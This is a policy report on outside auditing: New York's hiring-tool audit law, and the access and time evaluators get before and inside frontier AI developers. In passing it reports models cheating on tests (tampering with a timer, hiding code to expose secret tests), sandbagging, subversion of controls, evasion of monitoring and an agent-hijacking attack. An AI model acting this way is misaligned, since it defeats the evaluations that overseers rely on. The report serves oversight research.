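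Some employers also gave the auditor little data at first and shared the rest only when early results showed a problem. Others had not recorded candidates' sex or ethnicity, and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client without data on gender assumed that half its candidates were men, because half the US population is. Auditors also reported that people in the industry were guessing ethnicity and gender from names, although the city's rules forbid it. Impact ratios calculated this way may reflect errors in the guesses as much as the tool's treatment of candidates.

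Employers also decided whether they needed an auditor. Interviewees who knew how the rules came about said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. Job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its software is not covered.

The meaning of "independent" was also loose. The law bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the result, but many of the auditors interviewed already had a relationship with the companies they audited. Employers' own staff did some early audits, reasoning that another department was independent enough. Some auditors earned more from advising clients on AI than from auditing, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with those clients.

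Few of these obstacles were technical. Auditors struggled or failed to get ordinary, existing records, and the law gave them no power to demand those records from a vendor. They could refuse to complete the audit, but the employer could then look for a less demanding auditor.

### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Department had chosen to rely mainly on public complaints. A city spokesperson said the Department had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports a total of two complaints over the two years.

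The Department received few complaints partly because some got lost. When the Comptroller's staff posed as complainants and called the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of their calls never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. But misdirected calls can't explain much of the shortfall. If only a quarter of real complaints got through, the two received would imply about eight attempts in two years, in a city with thousands of employers.

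Job seekers had little basis for complaints because they could not see when an employer broke the law. Without notice, a rejected applicant doesn't know that a program was involved. Even if the applicant finds out, only the employer knows how much weight the score carried, which determines whether the law applied.

The Department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, relating to the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies published the results. The Department might have disproved these by investigating, and several could belong to one company. The Department had technical experts available in another city office but hardly used them.

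The 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The review therefore covered only companies that had at least tried to comply, and it couldn't catch an employer that had published nothing.

According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the Department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route and record complaints properly, consult the technical experts, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding unreported breaches, or fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller's staff had found.

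The Department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Limited resources are a fair reason to set priorities, but the lack of evidence is a poor one, because the Department relied on complaints from people who rarely had evidence of non-compliance, and it had looked only at employers that published something.

Accounts differ on how much the Department could have done on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement. Both could be true if the Department is allowed to look for breaches without waiting for a complaint but can't force an employer to share its records.

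### Changes since the Comptroller's audit

The duties appear unchanged. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a review for employers published in August, describes the same annual audit, published summary and notice, and warns that enforcement could tighten quickly if the Department carries out the recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

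Other states have adopted parts of New York's approach without requiring audits. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated tools, and courts there may consider an employer's own bias tests in discrimination lawsuits. Since January 2026, Illinois has required notice and prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. Neither state's law depends on finding willing auditors, but job seekers may have less published evidence to help them prove discrimination than in New York.

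New York's law changed some behaviour. Columbia News Service reported that some employers stopped using hiring software, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Several auditors said the audits had prompted clients to document their systems and discuss them internally for the first time. It is unknown whether candidates were better off, because the employers that dropped the software went back to human reviewers, who aren't audited for bias.

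### What carries over to frontier developers

The main failures in New York arose because the law required employers to be audited without giving auditors a right to the data, and because enforcement relied on complaints about breaches that complainants could not see. Laws on frontier developers start from a better position on access to data. The Illinois law on AI developers entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer usually holds those materials itself, so the auditor doesn't have to persuade a vendor to share them.

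Null compliance should also be rarer among developers of the most capable AI models. New York's law covers thousands of employers, and whether it applies depends on how much weight a hiring manager gives to a score. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they announce them publicly. Thresholds such as annual revenue leave much less room to argue about which developers are covered, and an official can check, without waiting for a complaint, whether each one has published its report.

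Visibility helps less with what happens inside the company. If a frontier developer withholds an internal test result from its auditor, the public is no more likely to notice than a New York job seeker was to notice an unaudited program. The auditor might not notice either. New York's auditors had a prescribed formula and knew which records they needed to calculate it. An auditor of a frontier developer has no equivalent formula for whether safety controls work, so the auditor would find it harder to tell when something is missing.

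## How much access have developers given before releasing a model?

Developers of the most capable AI models have mostly chosen to invite outside testers, whereas New York's law made employers pay for audits that most had not wanted. Developers also decide how long a test lasts. For tests in 2025 and 2026 where the length and the evaluator's name are public, the evaluator usually had between three working days and three weeks. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days (four weeks). Evaluators learned more about the models they tested over those two years, but there is no sign that they got more time.

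### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that independent experts would help test their systems before release. That November, at the UK's summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Neither commitment specified how long testers would have, how much access they would get, or a penalty for breaking it.

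Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta, both close to releasing new models, had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Anthropic had released its latest models the month before without the institute testing them first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST said the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release that December (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). In 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation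 (CAISI), and the British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### What evaluators received

METR's tests of OpenAI's models show how the information given to evaluators has grown. In spring 2025, METR tested early versions of o3 for 15 days, and OpenAI shared some of its own test results. METR caught the model cheating in about 1% of attempts, for example by tampering with the timer that scored its work. METR saw nothing in the outputs to suggest sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but sandbagging might not show in outputs. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

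In the summer of 2025, METR used an AI monitor to read GPT-5's reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about things an evaluator can't observe, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide its thinking. METR (2026) received more access for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in the summer of 2026. It had the final model, its raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version that apparently had fewer safeguards. OpenAI also shared scores from other tests and reports of the model's misbehaviour inside the company.

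METR can't confirm most of this information. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, lists OpenAI's assurances, including that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. METR assumed these assurances were true without verifying them. A specific written assurance is still worth having, because a company would find a false one much harder to explain later than silence.

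UK AISI got the deepest access of any outside tester whose terms are public in this period. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse. It also turned off some safeguards and the system that bans accounts, so testers could keep attacking where an outsider would have lost access. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

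That account comes from the company. UK AISI and NIST announced the work in short notices that refer readers to the companies' posts.

The Substack writer miclchen collected the testing times that companies and evaluators have published in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. Several entries match a second source. OpenAI gives the 15 days for o3, METR's log gives the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR confirms that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gives the same starting date for the British test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where the table cites only miclchen, the figure is based on quotations in that list and should be treated with more caution. A dash means the source gives no detail.

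| Model | Evaluator | Time | Depth | Information supplied | What the evaluator lacked, by its own or the developer's account | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | – | – | METR, miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week for most of the work | – | – | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Some internal results, with context | The models' reasoning; tests during training | OpenAI |
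| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | The model and its reasoning | Answers to the checklist | – | METR, miclchen |
| Safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (July and August 2025) | UK AISI | May to August, in rounds | Helpful-only models, prototypes, some safeguards off | Policy guidance, design of safeguards, monitors' reasoning | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | 7 days at most | Early snapshot | – | – | Future of Life Institute, miclchen |
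| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 4 to 14 November | Two checkpoints, with reasoning | Answers to the most important questions | Reasoning from all its main tests; proof of the assurances | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | – | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | – | Time to develop new experiments | miclchen |
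| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk | 8 days | Two checkpoints | – | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (summer 2026) | METR | Not stated | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning | Setup guide, answers to a questionnaire, test scores, incidents | Deep access to internal systems | METR |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes the two other outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with published access terms, but these summaries also don't say how many days the tests lasted. It reports that SecureBio tested two early checkpoints and a railfree version with the biological filters off, and that UK AISI had early access for cyber tests.

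### Measured against 20 business days

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies with the Code's standard for outside evaluation. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator before a release was more than two weeks and at most three. This fits the three weeks that miclchen gives for METR's test of GPT-5, but it does not obviously fit UK AISI's three months on OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI may have counted only time with a single unreleased model, while UK AISI's work ran across two launches.

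Most of the tests in the table were far shorter than the 20 working days the Code recommends. The three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 were 15% of that period. The 15 days for o3 may be working days, since miclchen quotes METR as saying that its work took three weeks, but even then METR had three-quarters of the recommended time.

A test shorter than 20 business days doesn't by itself break the Code, which only suggests that length and did not apply to models released before August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could also plausibly have qualified for the Code's exception for "similarly safe" models, since METR judged it a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5.

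METR's log of that test shows that an evaluator may lose much of a nominal two weeks. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a later one on 7 November. METR sent its questions on 5 November and received answers to the most important ones on 10 November. On 11 November METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

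Counting the first and last days, METR had nine weekdays with any version of the model, six with the final checkpoint, and three after the warning about the bug. Its published results for the final model date from after the warning. METR published on 19 November, so it may have had a few more days to correct the report, but it did the main work in much less than the two weeks it gives as the length of the evaluation.

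Developers may already be using a model internally when outsiders test it before public release. According to the Future of Life Institute, outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after OpenAI had made it widely available to its own staff. METR worries about models that speed up AI research or escape human control, and both could happen inside a company before release. In its forecast of future risk, METR therefore assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in internal use 60 days before the release. If that were right, an evaluator who arrived two weeks before launch would have started more than six weeks after internal use began.

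### Tests without names, and releases without tests

In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google and xAI reported longer access than OpenAI did. Google reported more than three weeks and up to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4, so both may have met the 20 business days. But neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them how long they had or what they found. The figures come largely from the companies' own survey answers.

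The Chinese company Z.ai named a state-linked body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, as a partner for general safety tests. For Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute found no mention of outside evaluation. This is weak evidence that none took place, since a company can commission a test without disclosing it, but either way the reader of a system card has no outside findings to consult.

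Evaluators can partly fill the gap after release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023. Three of them, all on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, involved no company. These companies publish the weights of many of their models, so METR didn't need their permission. But a developer can't recall weights after people download them, so a test before release would have been more useful for these models than for a chatbot that the company can switch off.

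Google opened an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published safety documentation only weeks later. Time magazine reported that in August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. These included being open about how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that UK AISI and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5.

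Both sides could be partly right, because the company's answer doesn't settle when the tests took place. Google described the 6 May preview to the Future of Life Institute, and its evaluators could query that version with the safety filters off. Even a five-week test that ended on that day would have started on 1 April, a week after the public got the first version. A test in April came before release only if the "experimental" launch in March doesn't count as a release. A commitment to test before release therefore needs to define release, or a company can postpone testing by calling a launch "experimental".

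### Why developers keep tests short

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. People involved in the process told the newspaper that the time was shortened because OpenAI wanted to keep up with rivals such as Meta, Google and xAI. Testers' time evidently varied, since METR had 15 days. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, and OpenAI pointed to its automated tests.

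Automation saves time, but people still have to check the results. In the Codex-Max evaluation, METR used an AI monitor to search 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, which reviewers had to read, and they confirmed 14. A monitor also searches only for the kinds of fault that someone has already described.

Confidentiality also limits access. By default, OpenAI gives outsiders models that it intends to make public, and adds helpful-only versions or internal information when a test requires them. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and sensitive access comes with strict security measures. Longer testing also means that more people know about an unannounced product for longer. Developers rarely mention this concern in public, and it is a better reason to choose careful evaluators than to limit testing to three days.

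The hardest problem is that developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. Evaluators must either test an earlier version that the public will never use or wait for the final one and have almost no time to test it. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that testing unfinished checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The bug in the Codex-Max checkpoint is a reason not to assume this, although OpenAI found the bug and reported it to METR.

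Developers could reduce the conflict by giving evaluators an early checkpoint for building and debugging their tests, then a fixed number of days to rerun them on the final version. OpenAI already provides both versions in some cases. METR's log suggests that when something goes wrong, evaluators lose time with the final version rather than the early checkpoint.

### Whether evaluators used what they were offered

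Short testing periods favour evaluators who already have their tests ready. SecureBio can run question sets it has used before on a new model, and METR has a standard set of software tasks. An evaluator with a new question first has to develop an experiment, which may take longer than the whole testing period.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, before the model's release on 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo used some of its access but reached no conclusion. Its decision was probably more useful to readers than a hurried finding of no problems, because nobody could mistake it for approval.

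METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes a different limit. METR estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time, but the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by hiding code in its answers to reveal the secret tests.

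| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore needed OpenAI's own results to evaluate OpenAI's model. Another two weeks with the model might not have helped much, because METR's tasks were too easy to cheat on and included too few very long ones. Designing better tasks takes months, and METR can do most of that work without access to any unreleased model.

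Evaluators also depend on developers for computing. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens per attempt at a task, the highest limit METR had used. The 385 runs that its monitor checked could have used up to about 12 billion tokens in total, though most runs probably used less than the limit. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free tokens. OpenAI offers all its assessors money or credits, and some decline. Google and xAI gave their unnamed evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers.

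Long tests allow few repetitions. UK AISI had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network, a sequence of 32 steps, and the model completed it in 7 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had managed 2 of 10. For a model with 7 successes in 10, the standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%, and for the older model from about 3% to 56%. The two overlap, so the improvement is likely but its size is very uncertain. The number of attempts n needed to pin down a success rate near 70% to within 10 percentage points is:

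n ≈ 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81

UK AISI would have needed about eight times as many attempts. OpenAI's summary doesn't explain why the institute made ten, but limits on time and computing are the obvious possibilities. Equipment can also limit testing. Irregular, a security company, ran 197 hacking challenges on GPT-5.6 Sol and 205 on GPT-5.5, and attributed the small difference to the availability of devices.

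Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested how dangerous a criminal could make them by further training. It asked outsiders to review these experiments instead of repeating them, saying that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to run them. The reviewers' recommendations led OpenAI to change the experiments. But OpenAI had chosen what to try, so the review can't show what an independent team would have tried.

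Early access may also help evaluators after pre-release testing ends, so a count of pre-launch findings can miss its value. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and CAISI used it to learn how the system worked. The team later attacked the released product and found two vulnerabilities. Combined with a method of hijacking the AI itself, they let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

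Finally, small organisations have to choose which work to take on. METR lists six reports made in partnership with developers in 2025 and only two in the first nine months of 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. But it also ran two longer exercises in 2026 on the risks from developers' internal models. In its report on Sol, METR says it wants deep access to a developer's internal systems because no traditional test before a release can show whether training is teaching models to evade the company's monitoring.

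## What may the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see?

Evaluators who test a model before launch work from what the developer sends them, usually for days or a few weeks. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in the companies' offices and on the companies' systems, in one case for four months.

The idea came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed in a September essay that AI laboratories bring outside evaluators in directly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Altman's phrase was "employee-like access", while Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes Anthropic's pledge as "employee-level access". Neither phrase defines the access precisely, because an accountant and a research engineer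 at the same company see very different things.

Evaluators could already learn a good deal without working inside the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast their work was progressing. But METR depended on what the companies chose to provide, whereas an employee can open a document that nobody mentioned or ask a colleague about an odd result. A fair test of "employee-like" access is whether evaluators can come across things they did not know to ask about.

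### The terms side by side

The table covers the five arrangements that put evaluators inside one of the two companies. A dash means that the sources give no detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Six | Six | Number not given; OpenAI approves each person | – | – |
| Duration | – | Four months | Six weeks from early December | – | – |
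| Open | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Internal models and systems, including model internals |
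| Closed | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture (accounts differ) | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible, insecure or proprietary; internal messaging | Anything further that OpenAI declines to open; internal messaging | Other training runs; internal messaging | Internal messaging |
| Who chooses the questions | METR, on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims | Agreed topic: OpenAI's own alignment tests | METR, within the one run | Mainly the needs of OpenAI's researchers |
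| Who may be interviewed | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff on an approved list; Apollo can ask for others | Pre-approved researchers | – | – |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | – | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | METR takes no payment | – |

### Anthropic: six people and three tiers

Anthropic said on 15 October that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). This may be as useful as the system access, since employees can point out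 problems that no document records.

Accounts differ about what METR can see. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) would remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter version of the Reuters story, gives the same subjects as grounds for redacting what METR publishes, and so does UA.News, which relays a TechCrunch report. In Reuters' account METR can't see the architecture, while in the other two it can but may have to leave it out of its reports.

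METR can probably do most of its work without customer data or legal advice, but details of a model's architecture are harder to do without. Safety researchers worry that new models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and a model's design may affect how much of its reasoning appears as readable text. If METR can't examine the design, it must infer how much is missing from the model's behaviour or rely on what Anthropic tells it.

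Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Krell argued that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results, and still couldn't read everything. He nevertheless preferred the arrangement to none. The comparison also fails because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, a point Krell didn't raise.

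Some evidence supports Krell's worry about volume. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR's team at Anthropic should have much longer than the six days those researchers had on site, though the sources give no end date.

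Anthropic is still developing a three-tier system for evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrowly defined investigations, and those in the middle tier receive more information. The tiers also differ in how freely evaluators can publish, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to report what they see.

SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, is in Anthropic's first tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. This is closer to refereeing a paper than to running an experiment, because SecureBio starts from an argument Anthropic has already written. Anthropic says it will consider wider access once the review is done.

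Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. The planned work includes model evaluations, attacks on the models' safeguards and tests of whether models behave as intended. Accenture has other business with Anthropic, and a damning report from Faculty could strain that relationship. This conflict of interest is less serious for a test whose method others can repeat than for a judgement on whether Anthropic's practices are sound.

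Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI: access to match each question

Under the arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November, what an assessor (OpenAI's term) may see depends on the question under study. OpenAI says in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Examples include checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, though an assessor may not get all of these.

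Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of the four projects. Its staff will investigate "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. If all six work full-time for four months, they will spend about 100 person-weeks on the project, compared with the six person-weeks METR and Redwood Research had for their summer pilot at OpenAI.

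OpenAI lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can test the first two by experiment if it has the right checkpoints. The third covers everything OpenAI's models have done inside the company and is much harder to establish. If Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no subversion, the rate would probably be below 0.03%, by the 3/n rule. With a million such records (an invented figure), as many as 300 attempts could remain. If OpenAI chose the records, the calculation would not apply to the rest.

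For the first stage, OpenAI is providing its monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. To test the third claim, Apollo also needs unflagged records, which would include any attempts the monitors missed. The published list of access, as Mowshowitz quotes it, applies to the first stage, while the claim about internal use seems to belong to the second.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a few models, at least one of them internal-only, and read their raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.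 Transluce can run some of its own tests on the models.

Six weeks contain 30 weekdays, so even with the Christmas holidays Transluce will have more than the 20 business days the EU's Code of Practice suggests. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It calls the project a first step and plans to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment.

METR works with both companies, so its terms with each offer the fairest comparison. At Anthropic it can assess the company's risks, incidents and practices. At OpenAI it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within it, including searching for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI has also agreed in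 principle to a further METR review of its monitoring.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October. According to Mother Jones, METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. A lack of staff would not explain why OpenAI agreed to a narrower scope than METR had asked for, though METR is small and may have had few people to spare after sending six to Anthropic.

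The limit to one run matters because OpenAI's known problems may extend beyond that run. In the week of the announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". METR could look for such incidents in the chosen run, but it couldn't check the total number.

Researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will use its software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

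The Goodfire arrangement makes the January 2026 claim that outsiders had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models partly out of date. Goodfire will examine the internals of OpenAI's models, but mainly to help OpenAI improve them. The access listed for Apollo, Transluce and METR at OpenAI covers models, checkpoints, data and records, with no explicit mention of activations. Of these four, Goodfire therefore has the clearest right to look inside the models, though its work is the least like an independent assessment.

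### Approved interviewees and withheld information

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's staff may interview. Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who approaches them and isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees. It also has a process for formally confirming what assessors learn informally, which affects what they can publish.

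If an engineer who isn't on the list thinks a safety test gave a misleading result and wants to tell Apollo, Apollo can't discuss it in any depth until it has told OpenAI. Even if OpenAI agrees at once, the engineer's managers may find out who asked for the conversation, and an engineer who expects that may say nothing. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's encouragement to its employees comes closer to this, although it is unclear from the sources whether METR's conversations there are confidential.

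An approved list also helps by giving the people on it clear permission to talk and letting a company ensure that staff who handle trade secrets know the rules. But a shorter list of people assessors may not question, such as those who work on acquisitions, would protect secrets with less effect on everyone else.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. An outsider can challenge a claim of infeasibility, because whether the data can be extracted is a factual question. The other two grounds are broader. Almost anything about how OpenAI trains a model could count as intellectual property, including the reward that might have encouraged the behaviour under investigation. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers should at least learn if a gap was large.

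If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, it first raises the matter with its contact there. It can then take the dispute to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If that isn't enough, it can go to the committee directly. The committee is independent of the managers who refused access, but it is still part of OpenAI, and no outsider can overrule it. Delay could matter as much as refusal, since a two-week dispute uses up a third of a six-week assessment.

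Transluce has also promised to publish what extra access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If all four assessors did this, readers could compare how the terms worked in practice instead of relying on the announcements. Assessors would still not know to request records that nobody had mentioned to them.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, while it was still finalising contracts with the assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

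According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who was also fired, wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

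The three also sent OpenAI's safety leadership an open letter. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, but gave no details. It said it agreed with the letter on keeping models monitorable and remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

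Outsiders cannot check either account, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and Korbak says it gave him its reasons only orally. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that, so it did not deny that contact with evaluators played a part. The two sides dispute whether that contact broke the rules and whether rule-breaking was the real reason for the firings.

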